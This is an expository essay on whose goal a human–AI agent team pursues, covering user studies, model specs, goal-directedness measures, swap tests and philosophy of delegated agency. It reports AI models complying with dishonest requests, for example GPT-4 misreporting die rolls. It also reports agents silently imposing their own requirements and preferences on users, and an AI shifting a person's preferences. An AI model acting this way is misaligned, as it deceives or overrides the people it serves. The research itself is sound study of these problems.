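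Sixteen people each completed one task with Sidecar and one without it. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for considering alternatives they wouldn't have thought of was 6 with Sidecar and 4 without it, and for mental demand it was 5 with Sidecar and 2.5 without it. They spent 13% of their waiting time in other browser tabs with Sidecar, compared with 35% without it. The waits were about equally long, so much of the reviewing replaced things like email and shopping. While the agent was still working, six people discovered a decision they didn't want.

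Pu and colleagues did not measure how much users deferred to the agent, and a person can consider an alternative and still accept the agent's choice. The comparison task had no side panel, so the improvement may have come partly from the panel's chat box or its suggestions. Choosing which decisions to show was also hard. One designer did not care how the app's algorithm worked but wanted to know where the agent had got its spacing and font. If the model flags the wrong decisions, the user spends effort on them and does not see the ones she cares about.

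### Both sides, or the user's view first

An agent that lists alternatives can still describe one more favorably than the rest. To counter this, the agent could make the best case for each option, or the user could state her own view before she hears the agent's. Both ideas address the agent's behavior in the assigned-lean trial, where it usually spoke first and rarely explained why an expert might disagree. But the trial didn't test either one, so it offers only indirect evidence that they would help.

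That evidence is discouraging about stating a view first, because even analysts who had already taken a side often switched when the agent disagreed. In the Washington study, everyone stated a belief before seeing any results, and those shown a single extreme result still moved towards it. Nobody skipped this step, so we can't know whether they would have moved further without it. A related measure, though weaker than committing to a view, is to wait before accepting an answer. Pu and colleagues cite earlier research in which deliberate delays made people reflect more and rely less on automation.

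The evidence for presenting both sides is somewhat better. The Washington display explained the reasons for each choice and the trade-offs between them, and people who saw it put less weight on extreme results. But they also saw how each choice changed the result, which may have mattered more than the explanations. A direct test could repeat the assigned-lean trial and use a second coin flip to decide whether the agent argues for one option or for both. If two-sided arguments work, the 72-point gap should shrink. However, such arguments would take longer to read and would give the user back a decision she may have been glad to hand over.

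How the two parties talk also affects who sets the requirements. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro played both the users and the assistants in writing, travel planning and data analysis tasks. Assistants normally introduced 31% of the requirements. Their share rose to 51% when the simulated users were encouraged to ask open questions, such as "could you look into those topics?", and to 70% when they were encouraged to be vague. In one session, the user suggested only that two navigation problems might be relevant to a literature review, and the assistant decided, among other things, that the review must be one flowing narrative without subheadings.

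A user can keep more control by being specific, but she then has to work out what she wants. Designers can also make the agent message the user before each action, which gives her a chance to reject requirements it would otherwise apply silently. In simulations, this lengthened conversations from an average of 13.7 turns to 17.0. Across the simulations, sessions with more requirements didn't produce better work. Real users may benefit less than simulated ones, because they get tired of reading messages.

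### Rules for the model

A developer can try to change the planner's tendencies directly, which takes none of the user's time. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions are underspecified, an agent should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling real-world side effects. OpenAI also says it aims to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) adds that models should give users the information they need to make their own decisions. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version, said that models should clarify assumptions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". The changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists for the August 2026 version mostly concern other matters, such as teenagers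 and false premises.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends Claude to have, and plays a large part in Claude's training. Anthropic sums up its approach to users as treating them "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". The company also admits in the constitution that Claude may not always live up to its ideals.

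These rules would clearly forbid an agent from booking whichever flight pays the highest commission, but they give much less guidance on choosing among the eleven flights to Chicago. The agent should act for the woman's benefit, but that could mean saving her $120 or getting her there with more time to spare. It should give her the information she needs, but she doesn't need to hear about all fifty choices in a complicated task. An agent that books the earliest flight for everyone out of habit isn't obviously steering anyone with an agenda. The agent still has to judge when a choice matters enough to raise with her, and its own tendencies will affect that judgement.

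Outsiders also have little evidence of how well models follow such rules when they act as agents, which is when they make many of their unstated choices. The compliance tests OpenAI published in March 2026 cover only text conversations, and the company measures behaviour in agentic settings internally.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes more specific guidance. It says agents should recognise when a harmless request is ambiguous enough that they should challenge it or ask a human to check. It also says the amount of oversight a task gets should depend partly on whether the action can be undone and how far success is a matter of preference. An agent should therefore be readier to ask before it buys a non-refundable ticket than before it drafts an email. This guidance is sensible, but so far it is only a proposal.

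### Keeping a record of goals

An agent could leave fewer choices to its own tendencies if it knew why the user wanted something. In a proposal from Microsoft, *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) suggest keeping a lasting record that connects each request to the user's broader goals. The record would distinguish goals the user has endorsed from those the AI has only inferred. If the woman's record said she was trying to keep her project under budget, the agent would have a good reason to book the $190 flight.

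Molinaro and colleagues want both sources because each is incomplete. They cite research in which people left out objectives that they later recognised as important, so an AI might help by suggesting objectives. But they argue that an AI can't establish what a person wants by inference, because many of her priorities never appear in anything it can see. They have not tested the proposal, which would take effort to maintain and would raise obvious privacy questions. Stored preferences can also outlast their purpose, as the notes about short answers did.

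The greatest danger is that the agent could record its own habits as the user's goals. Suppose the agent has booked three early flights on its own initiative, infers from them that the user likes to leave early, and asks her to confirm this. If she approves the entry as casually as she approved the flights, the agent's preference will appear in the record as a goal she has endorsed, and every later agent that consults the record will treat it as hers.

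## Can the team's goal be read off its behaviour?

People often can't say which decisions their agent made, and a stored record of goals can fill up with the agent's habits, so the team's behaviour may be better evidence of its goal. The team's effective goal is, by definition, the ranking of outcomes that best predicts its behaviour. To find that ranking, we need a way to score predictions, but we can't tell from a good score whether the human or the planner produced the predicted behaviour.

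### Scoring a prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Suppose two people try to forecast a team's choices. The first has no idea and gives every option the same probability. The second assumes that the team is pursuing a certain utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, but assumes nothing else, not even that the team is good at pursuing it. MEG measures how much better the second forecaster does:

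MEG_U(π) = max over m in M_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log m(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The team's behaviour, as the probability of each choice in each situation |
| U | The utility function we are testing |
| D | A decision (the sum Σ_D adds up all of them) |
| Pa_D | What the decision-maker can observe at that point |
| n_D | The number of options in the decision |
| M_U | The forecasts that someone who assumes U might make |
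| m | One of those forecasts |
| E_π | The average over what the team actually does |

M_U contains the most random (maximum-entropy) behaviour for each average utility the team could achieve, from the worst to the best. The behaviour is as random as possible so that the forecaster assumes nothing beyond U. Each forecast in M_U represents a different level of competence, and taking the maximum selects the one that best fits the team's behaviour.

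In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best forecaster who assumes the mouse wants cheese gives that move a probability of 0.8, for an average log score of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing averages log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or one bit.

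### One team with two scores

Suppose a team makes many decisions with four options each. It picks the human's favourite in 60% of cases and the planner's favourite in 80%. We can test two utility functions, one that gives 1 to the human's favourite and 0 to everything else, and one that does the same for the planner's favourite. If the team picks a favourite with probability p, the best forecaster assigns probability p to that option and divides the remaining probability equally among the other three. The utility function's score is p log p + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/3) + log 4.

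| | Human's favourite (p = 0.6) | Planner's favourite (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| p log p | −0.31 | −0.18 |
| (1 − p) log((1 − p)/3) | −0.81 | −0.54 |
| log 4 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Score in nats | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The highest possible score is log 4, or 1.39, so the planner's favourites get about half the maximum and the human's about a fifth.

Both scores can be positive because the human and the planner often have the same favourite. The two percentages add up to 140, so at least 40% of the team's choices must be favourites of both. But the same scores, 0.27 and 0.67, are compatible with different outcomes when the two disagree. If exactly 40% of the choices are shared favourites, another 20% are the human's favourite alone and 40% are the planner's alone, so the human prevails in a third of the disagreements. If 60% are shared favourites, 20% are the planner's alone and 20% are nobody's favourite,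 so the human never prevails.

Neither score shows whose goal the team is pursuing. Suppose the team always chooses the planner's favourite option, the human approves it without reading it, and it happens to match her own favourite in 60% of cases. Her favourites still score 0.27, though she had no influence on the choices. A high score shows only that a ranking predicts what the team does. The ranking might come from the human, from the model's training, from the model's guess about the human, or from a company that pays commission.

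A score can even be positive because the team avoids what someone wants, since knowing what a team avoids helps predict what it will choose. A team that never picks the human's favourite scores log(4/3), or 0.29, slightly more than one that picks it 60% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure can rate a policy that minimises a utility function as highly as one that maximises it. They note that making the score negative whenever the policy does worse than chance could fix this.

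### Which options count

The result also depends on which options we include. Suppose 110 flights go to Chicago that day and eleven of them land before noon. The agent shows the woman its three favourites among the eleven, and she takes the one she likes best. Her taste is unrelated to the agent's, except that both rank the flights that land too late at the bottom. This time we grade each flight by its place in the ranking, so a second choice scores higher than a tenth choice.

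| Options counted | "Lands before noon" | Her ranking | The agent's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 110 flights | 2.30 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| The eleven that land before noon | 0 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| The three she sees | 0 | 1.10 | 0 |

If we count only the shortlisted flights as options, her choices fit her own ranking perfectly and the agent's not at all. If we count all eleven suitable flights, the agent's ranking scores twice as high as hers. The team always books one of the agent's top three flights, but one of hers only two thirds of the time. If we count every flight that day, most of each score comes from the stated objective, which both rankings follow.

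Someone who looks only at the shortlist will therefore think that the woman is in charge, while looking only at the eleven hides how her request ruled out nine flights in ten. We should count the three to find out whether she chooses well from what she sees. But we need the larger sets to identify the effective goal, because it concerns what the team brings about, and the team could have booked any of the flights she never saw.

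MacDermott and colleagues found a related pattern in a small simulation, in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal area while avoiding a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the agent's score for its actual objective fell, because more behaviours would have satisfied that objective. Its score for the best-fitting objective stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area and so its behaviour looked aimed at that part alone. Similarly, an underspecified request can be satisfied in many ways, and a planner with a regular tendency keeps choosing the same one.

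We also have to decide in advance what a ranking may depend on. MacDermott and colleagues note that if the utility function can refer to the policy's own actions, any deterministic policy gets a perfect score. The team could then score perfectly on the goal of booking exactly the flights it booked.

### Changing one member at a time

If the human and the planner usually favour the same options, we could watch them for a long time without learning whose ranking matters. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a more general limit. In their example, a medical AI knows exactly how each treatment affects the patients it has seen, and always chooses the treatment it expects to work best. Even with complete data on its decisions and their results, we may be unable to predict which of two treatments it will choose for patients who also take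 a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two different internal models of the disease can fit all the data and recommend opposite treatments, so we would have to put the AI in the new situation to find out what it would do.

We can do the same with a team by running two swap tests. In one, we keep the planner and change the human's objective, for example by asking for the cheapest flight on some trips and the most comfortable on others. In the other, we keep the objective and change the planner. A farmer uses the same causal reasoning to find out whether the seed or the fertiliser makes the difference, varying them separately and assigning them to plots at random.

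| If we change the objective | If we change the planner | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome changes | Outcome stays the same | The stated objective determines the outcome |
| Outcome stays the same | Outcome changes | The planner's tendency determines it |
| Outcome changes | Outcome changes | Both matter |
| Outcome stays the same | Outcome stays the same | Something else determines it, such as a lack of alternatives |

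Testing every combination of planner and objective is best, because the planner's effect can depend on the objective. Suppose one agent prefers early flights and another prefers cheap ones, and they book these fares.

| Request | Early-leaning agent | Price-leaning agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Land before noon" | $310 | $190 |
| "The cheapest flight that lands before noon" | $190 | $190 |

Changing the agent makes a difference of $120 under the first request but no difference under the second, so anyone who changed it only under the second would wrongly conclude that the choice of agent doesn't matter.

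The results can mislead if the new planner is worse at finding flights, because the outcomes will change even though both planners favour the same things. We can check for this by looking for a pattern in the change. An agent that leans towards large airlines will move bookings to them, while an incompetent one will scatter bookings. Changing the planner can also fail to reveal a tendency that both planners share. And a planner can change the outcomes without having a goal, as the agent that always takes the first listing does.

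### What researchers have swapped so far

Most published experiments have changed only the planner. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, gave three models the same page of eight products and asked them to pick a good one for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of trials with fitness watches, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25%. A user may not notice when the model changes. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's purchases shifted considerably between products, and it went from favouring the bottom row of the page to favouring the top row.

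The same experiments show how a shared tendency can stay hidden. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Changing the model would reveal the different column preferences but could easily miss the shared preference for the top row. Allouah and colleagues had to shuffle the products to find it.

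Kireyev compared 28 models from eight companies on the same hotel bookings. More capable models made more consistent choices, but they didn't agree more closely on what to choose. This suggests that the choice of planner will still matter as models improve. Five of the 28 always took the first hotel, so whoever orders the listings would control 88% to 100% of their bookings.

The assigned-lean trial tests a change of planner more cleanly than a comparison between two models, which can also differ in skill. It kept the same underlying model and used a coin flip to set which option the agent favoured. Herdagdelen and colleagues also had people make the final decisions, unlike the shopping studies. However, every analyst worked for the same board on the same question, so the trial can't show how much their choices would have changed with a different objective.

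Allouah and colleagues tested, on a small scale, how changing the user's objective affects the models' choices. When they told the models to prioritise price and ignore position, the models became much more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the shop's "Overall Pick" badge, but products at the top still had an advantage. Telling them only to ignore position made little difference. The user's objective therefore changed how the models weighed the products, but it did not remove a tendency the user had told them to drop. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) comes close to varying both the user's objective and the model. The amount a model would pay for features of a hotel room depended on the model, and shifted further, sometimes to extremes, with the information it had about the user.

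Priyanshu and colleagues found that asking for the cheapest flight nearly closed the gap between rich and poor users with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but not with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A precise objective therefore doesn't always remove the planner's effect. However, no human chose among the recommendations.

A fuller test could add a second coin flip to the analyst trial. The board would ask half the analysts which policy grows more food and the other half which makes farms more profitable, independently of which measure each analyst's agent favoured. If the analysts asked about food measured yield per hectare even when their agent argued for yield per unit of cost, the stated objective would be limiting the agent's influence. With fifty analysts, each combination would have only about a dozen, so the test would probably need more people.

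### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Swap tests can show what changes the outcome, but inferring what anyone wants requires further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide behaviour into a reward function, which represents what someone wants, and a decision procedure, which turns wants into actions and includes the person's mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some decision procedure would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A team that keeps booking the most expensive flight may want expensive flights and be good at finding them, want cheap flights and always choose the worst option, or want nothing and book out of habit.

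The paper's main result is that we can't rule out the perfectly incompetent team by choosing the simplest explanation. We can take any explanation, reverse its reward function, and add an instruction to pursue the opposite of whatever the reward function recommends. The two reversals cancel out, and the new explanation is hardly longer than the old one. The explanation from habit is among the simplest. A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, because it has to specify all her biases and their strengths. Observing her for longer doesn't help either, because the proof already assumes that we know what she would do in every situation.

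The problem is especially hard when an AI has influenced someone. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person who pursues one thing when left alone and another after an AI intervenes. She may want different things in the two situations and pursue each rationally, or she may want the same thing throughout, and the AI has overridden her. An analyst who gives up yield per hectare after hearing the agent's argument fits both descriptions, and we can't tell from her choice alone which is right.

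Armstrong and Mindermann leave room for such inferences. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what roughly sensible behaviour looks like. MEG contains an assumption of this kind, because its forecasts allow for random mistakes but not for every conceivable bias. If we also make the score negative for behaviour that is worse than chance, a team that wants cheap flights but always books the most expensive one no longer counts as successfully pursuing low fares. These assumptions are reasonable, but we can't establish them from the bookings alone.

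The objection weakens claims about what someone wants more than claims about a team's effective goal, which only has to predict what the team does. A team that seeks expensive flights and succeeds will book the same flight tomorrow as a team that seeks cheap ones and always fails, so the ranking "most expensive first" predicts the behaviour of both.

In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong hand at poker and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing with great confidence. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. To tell which one she has, we need evidence beyond the call itself. We could examine how she reached her decision, provided we interpreted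 her reasoning correctly, or watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

Neither method is conclusive for language models. Arghal and colleagues note that someone who can design an agent's environments can in principle identify its goal from behaviour, but only if the agent maximises utility perfectly, generalises perfectly to new environments and can observe everything relevant. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, which is partly why they also look inside the network.

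### Is the goal in the observer's model?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score such as MEG describes how well a system fits the framework chosen to model it. One of their reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin. A team that keeps booking the 6:10 flight may be pursuing early arrivals in general, or only on days with an afternoon meeting.

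Another reason, which bears directly on teams, is that the formal framework behind MEG models a single agent in an environment that doesn't react to its plans. If there are two mice in the maze and each watches the other, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do. A planner that anticipates what the human will approve and a human who allows for the planner's habits are in a similar position. Game theory can model them, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the modeller must first decide whether the two are cooperating or competing.

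Much of this is right. In the example of the flights to Chicago, the best-fitting ranking changed with the options we counted. But a result can depend on a framework without being arbitrary. Two observers who agree on the options, the outcomes and the ranking they are testing will calculate the same score from the same behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

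Swap tests depend less on the framework, because they measure changes in outcomes and don't require us to attribute a goal to anyone. They also capture whatever the human and the planner do in anticipation of each other, so we don't have to model it. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly recommend putting agents in realistic simulations and observing how they behave under different constraints. The observer still has to choose what to record. Someone who records only whether the woman's flight landed before noon will find that changing her agent makes no difference, even though it changes the fare by $120.

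## Does the goal belong to the human who set it or to the model that planned?

If switching agents lowers the woman's fare from $310 to $190, the agent affected the outcome. But a tailwind can also affect a flight without having a goal, so knowing what changed the result doesn't tell us whose goal the team was pursuing. The simplest answer is that the goal is the woman's, because she asked for the flight and can call it off.

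### The case for the human

Philosophers worked out this answer mostly while asking who is to blame when a self-driving car or a military robot kills someone. Some had argued that such machines act so independently that nobody is responsible for what they do. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, replied that the machines are agents but don't act independently. A self-driving car heads for a destination, responds to what its sensors detect and follows traffic rules. But it can't discuss the reasons for its actions, and somebody can always take over, stop it or change its software.

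Nyholm compares the car to a small child. When a child plays with its toys while a parent watches, the child is acting on its own, because it chose to play. When the parent tells the child to rake leaves and checks the work, the two are acting together. The child serves a goal that the parent set, even if the child does most of the work. Similarly, a car driving someone to buy groceries serves a goal that the person set. Nyholm concludes that people and machines collaborate, with the people there to "initiate, supervise, and manage" what the machines do. Responsibility can follow the same pattern. If an adult gets a child to help rob a bank, we hold the adult responsible, even if the child carries the gun.

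Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts much of this but denies that the passenger and the car are doing anything together. Two people who happen to walk side by side aren't going for a walk together, because they lack a shared intention. Köhler thinks Michael Bratman's account of shared intention suits Nyholm best. On that account, each person must intend that they both take the walk. Each must also intend that they do so because of both intentions and through plans that fit together, and all this must be common knowledge between them. A car can do its job without meeting any of these conditions. It can aim to reach an address while the passenger aims to use it to get home. Köhler argues that adding a chain of command doesn't help Nyholm, because people who act together under orders still need a shared intention.

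On Köhler's view, the passenger is using an instrument that is also an agent, as the police do with a trained dog. Existing norms require trainers to prepare the dog properly and warn buyers about the risks, and require handlers to protect bystanders. Köhler sees no moral difference between using a dog and using an unpredictable machine if each has a 5% chance of hurting someone.

Nyholm and Köhler agree that responsibility lies with humans. In Nyholm's account, the human sets a single goal and the machine serves it, but Köhler's account leaves room for two goals. The woman wants to attend a meeting in Chicago, and the agent aims to book a flight that lands before noon on Thursday. If the meeting moves to Friday, the agent still achieves its goal by booking the Thursday flight, even though that doesn't achieve hers.

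Neither argument shows that the team's effective goal is the human's. A handler can be responsible for a dog bite she never wanted, because responsibility depends partly on what she could have foreseen and prevented. Similarly, the woman may be partly responsible for paying an extra $120, since she could have mentioned the price, but that doesn't mean she was trying to spend more.

### When the human is meant to do all the steering

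The goal would more clearly be the human's if all the direction came from her. *Cyborgism* (2023), a proposal for AI safety research by Nicholas Kees Dupuis, aims for this by using base models, which are trained only to predict text and not to act as assistants. According to Dupuis, such a model continues whatever text it gets without steering towards any outcome. The human works with it through a program such as Loom, which displays several continuations as the branches of a tree. She follows the promising ones, abandons the others and goes back whenever she likes, so that she is "the only one steering". Dupuis contrasts this with using agents, which bring in preferences that the user can't see or properly understand.

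Frequent choices give a person more influence. If Loom offers a user three continuations at each of ten points, she is choosing one of 59,049 possible texts, which takes 15.8 bits of selection. Picking one of three finished plans takes only 1.6 bits. But the model still writes every branch. If its training data contained far more business trips that start at dawn than at noon, most of the itineraries it offers her will start at dawn. So a model can have a tendency without steering towards anything, and its user can only choose among the branches that this tendency produces.

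Dupuis saw a significant risk that people would build systems in which the human is not the source of agency, partly because nobody had defined the idea precisely. One reader of *Cyborgism* objected that nobody has a way to tell whether the human is still in charge. Dupuis agreed that answering this seems critical to the project. Another reader expected a failure to look more like the pair taking on a goal that neither the human nor the AI had before than like a struggle for power.

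### Three kinds of gap

Suppose the woman sleeps through every flight and doesn't care where she sits, and the agent always books an aisle seat. A ranking that puts aisle seats first will predict the team's bookings, but she has no such goal. The agent hasn't displaced any goal of hers either, because she would have been equally happy with any seat, and everything she wanted from the trip still determines the outcome.

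The $310 fare is different because she would have cared about it, and would have taken the $190 flight if she had seen it. Going to Chicago was still her idea, but she wasn't willing to pay $120 more for an earlier start. To locate responsibility, Nyholm proposes asking, among other questions, whose preferences about driving style a car follows. The booking agent didn't follow the woman's preferences about price, and her right to cancel doesn't change that, because she never saw the cheaper flight.

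This test depends on what she would have chosen if she had known the options, and sometimes that has no clear answer. If she has never thought about early starts, she may accept the 6:10 if the agent mentions the quiet airport and refuse it if the agent mentions the alarm clock. In that case, we can't say that the agent followed or overrode her preference.

In the third case, the agent acts against what she said. The goal can still be hers after one such failure, just as a taxi passenger is still going to the station when the driver misses a turn. But Gemini 2.5 Flash kept recommending expensive flights to rich users who had asked for the cheapest. When an agent regularly departs from the request in the same direction, the request no longer predicts what the team does, and the team is in effect pursuing a different goal from the one the human stated.

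Nyholm's account is meant for machines that people can stop or update, and he accepts that it may fail where people lose that control. Even with that control, being able to stop an agent protects a person's goal only if the person can tell when to stop it. The rich users in this example could have stopped Gemini at any time, but they had little reason to do so unless they knew that cheaper flights existed.

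### Leaving the means open on purpose

The woman left gaps in her request innocently, but a person may also leave a gap because she expects the machine to fill it in a way she would rather not ask for. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues investigated this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes the work.

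Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more if they reported a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, and others had a machine report it for them. The researchers varied how people instructed the machine.

| Who reported, and how people gave instructions | What people chose | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | The number to report | 95% |
| A machine, by rules | The number it should report for each roll | About 75% |
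| A machine, by examples | Training data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | About half |
| A machine, by goal | A point on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

Vagueness can't explain the drop in honesty from 95% to 75%, because people who write rules have to specify every false number. Delegation itself seems to make lying easier. Honesty fell much further when people no longer had to spell out the lie, but vagueness may not be the only reason. The scale also offered people profit as an official option, and some of them may not have known how much the machine would lie at each setting.

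However, a machine in this game can earn more than the honest amount only by misreporting the die. Someone who understands this and selects "maximize profit" has chosen lying as surely as someone who writes "always report six". The vague instruction lets her get the lie told without asking for it. A landlord does something similar if he knows how his manager usually gets tenants out, tells him to have them out by June, and doesn't want to hear how.

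A detail missing from a person's request can still be part of her goal if she left it out because she knew how the agent would probably fill it in. Suppose a woman asks an agent to book flights that her employer pays for, and she has learned that it books roomier seats unless she mentions the price. If she leaves out the price for that reason, the roomy seat is part of her goal, even though someone reading the transcript would think the agent chose it.

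The machines in these studies also behaved more like instruments than human delegates did. When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, human agents carried out 42% of the fully dishonest requests in the die game and 26% in a game about tax evasion, even though they could earn a bonus by complying. GPT-4 carried out 93% and 61%. The most effective safeguard the researchers found was having the user explicitly forbid cheating in the task. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may refuse more often. But when a model complies this readily, it adds little to the user's dishonest goal beyond carrying it out.

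### The case for the model

In other situations the planner contributes something the user didn't supply, and the goal might then be the model's. Köhler's own premises give some support to this idea. Köhler assumes functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do in a system. On this theory, a system is an agent if it has states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how things should be, and the ability to act when the two don't match. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, would qualify because it represents the position on the board, aims to win and chooses moves that make winning more likely.

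Suppose a booking agent represents the flights on offer and keeps searching until it finds an early one, whoever the traveller is. We would then have similar grounds for saying that it aims at early flights. If this aim also predicts the team's departure times better than anything the woman wants, the team is pursuing the agent's goal for departure times. This can be true even though she started the search, just as a decorator with firm views on colour may follow their own taste in a kitchen that someone else hired them to paint.

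Köhler says an adult has less control over a child than a driver has over an automated vehicle, because the child has goals besides those the adult gives it. A planner with a stable preference that didn't come from its user would be more like the child than the vehicle. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never dropped its cautious recommendations when Park added commercial pressure, so some models may already have such preferences.

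An obvious objection is that a biased instrument has no aims. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too heavy makes every loaf a little small without trying to. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, report a simulation in which a bias also arises without intent. A person picks at random among four options that each give an average reward of 1. A simple learning program estimates each option's value from the true rewards and has no goal that conflicts with the person's.

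| Chance of a reward | Size of the reward | Share of the time at the top of the program's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 23% |
| 25% | 4 | 28% |
| 10% | 10 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 18% |

An unbiased program would presumably have put each option first a quarter of the time. This program's bias comes from how it learns. Each time the person tries an option, the program moves its estimate for that option a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, so the estimate for the safe option stays at 1. A win on the long shot lifts its estimate to about 10, and 22 failures in a row then bring it back below 1. Because the long shot wins only once in a hundred tries on average, its estimate is above 1 only about a fifth of the time. The option that pays 10 wins more often and so ranks first more often. The program does not aim to favour moderate gambles, though someone who watched its recommendations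 might conclude that it does.

A regular tendency toward some result is not enough to attribute the goal to the model. The model would also have to seek that result by different routes, like Bennett's food-seeking animal, and keep its preference when the user asks for something else. Few known tendencies pass both tests so far. A model that only guesses wrong about what its user wants is failing at her goal rather than pursuing its own.

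### The developer behind the tendency

Nyholm suggests that when a company monitors and updates the cars it has sold, the traveller sets the goal and the company determines the means. In 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. When a Tesla on autopilot crashed and killed the man inside, Tesla said that the customer is always in control and responsible. Nyholm points out that both companies promised to update their technology. Both therefore had power over how their cars drove, whatever they said about responsibility. Nyholm doesn't try to settle whether the traveller or the company is most responsible in such cases.

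The company's goals are also at work if it wanted the tendency. If a travel company trains its agent to favour flights that pay a commission, the trip serves both the woman's goal of reaching Chicago and the company's goal of earning money, and the agent may have no goal in the matter. It is much less likely that anyone chose to make a model book whichever hotel is listed first. A developer that didn't test for this may deserve blame, but the habit wasn't one of its aims.

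A company can also adopt a tendency it didn't plan. Suppose it discovers that its agent brings in more commission by booking expensive flights, and leaves the agent as it is. From then on, the tendency serves the company's purposes much as if engineers had designed it. The company is in the same position as the person who selects "maximize profit" and doesn't ask how the machine will do it.

The bookings look the same in all these cases, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the developer intended the tendency. We could find out from internal documents or from the company's response to a complaint. If the company learns that its agent passes over cheaper flights and corrects this within a week, the tendency was probably an accident.

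### Whom do people regard as the cause?

Another approach is to ask ordinary people. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave participants in Britain and the United States a story in which an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. Different groups read different versions of the story, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses.

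| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | – |
| Brown asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | – |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 48 | 78 | – |
| Brown asks for money, the AI decides to hack, and the developer had neglected safety tests | 38 | 73 | 82 |

With only two parties, people gave the higher causal rating to whoever chose the hacking. Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked Brown to make money and he decided to hack the bank. People then rated Brown 93 and the AI 27. An AI that chooses the means therefore gets most of the causal credit, though less than a human who does the same.

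The second and third versions differ in whether Brown or the AI sets the goal, but the ratings hardly changed between them. People seem to have responded to who chose the crime and paid little attention to who wanted the money, so the ratings should not be read as judgments about whose goal it was.

The ratings also depend on who else is in the story. Brown's rating fell from 51 to 38 in the version with a careless developer, even though in that version he also went shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which ought to have counted against him. The scores aren't shares of a fixed total, so the developer's rating of 82 didn't have to lower Brown's.

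These judgments may still matter, because courts often rely on common sense when they decide what caused a loss. But causing an outcome is different from aiming at it. We also can't infer much from a story about bank fraud about how people would judge an agent that picks one of eleven acceptable flights. Users' own sense of ownership doesn't settle whose goal it is either, since many analysts regarded a recommendation as their own even when a coin flip had decided much of the analysis behind it.

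### What if the AI changes what people want?

All these tests compare the outcome with what the human wants, so they work only if what she wants is a reliable standard. Mitelut and colleagues argue that it may not be. Researchers often define a safe AI as one that does what people intend, but an AI that can influence people's intentions can meet this definition by making them want what it is going to do anyway. Those people would approve of the result and feel in control, but Mitelut and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that this feeling is a poor guide to actual control.

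They illustrate the danger with another simulation. A person again chooses among four options that are equally good in the long run, and random influences make her value each option a little more or less over time. After 10,000 choices, she still uses all four. The researchers then add an AI that recommends the option it expects her to value most and increases how much she values it. This nudge is 1/200 the size of the random influences, yet she ends up choosing a single option almost every time.

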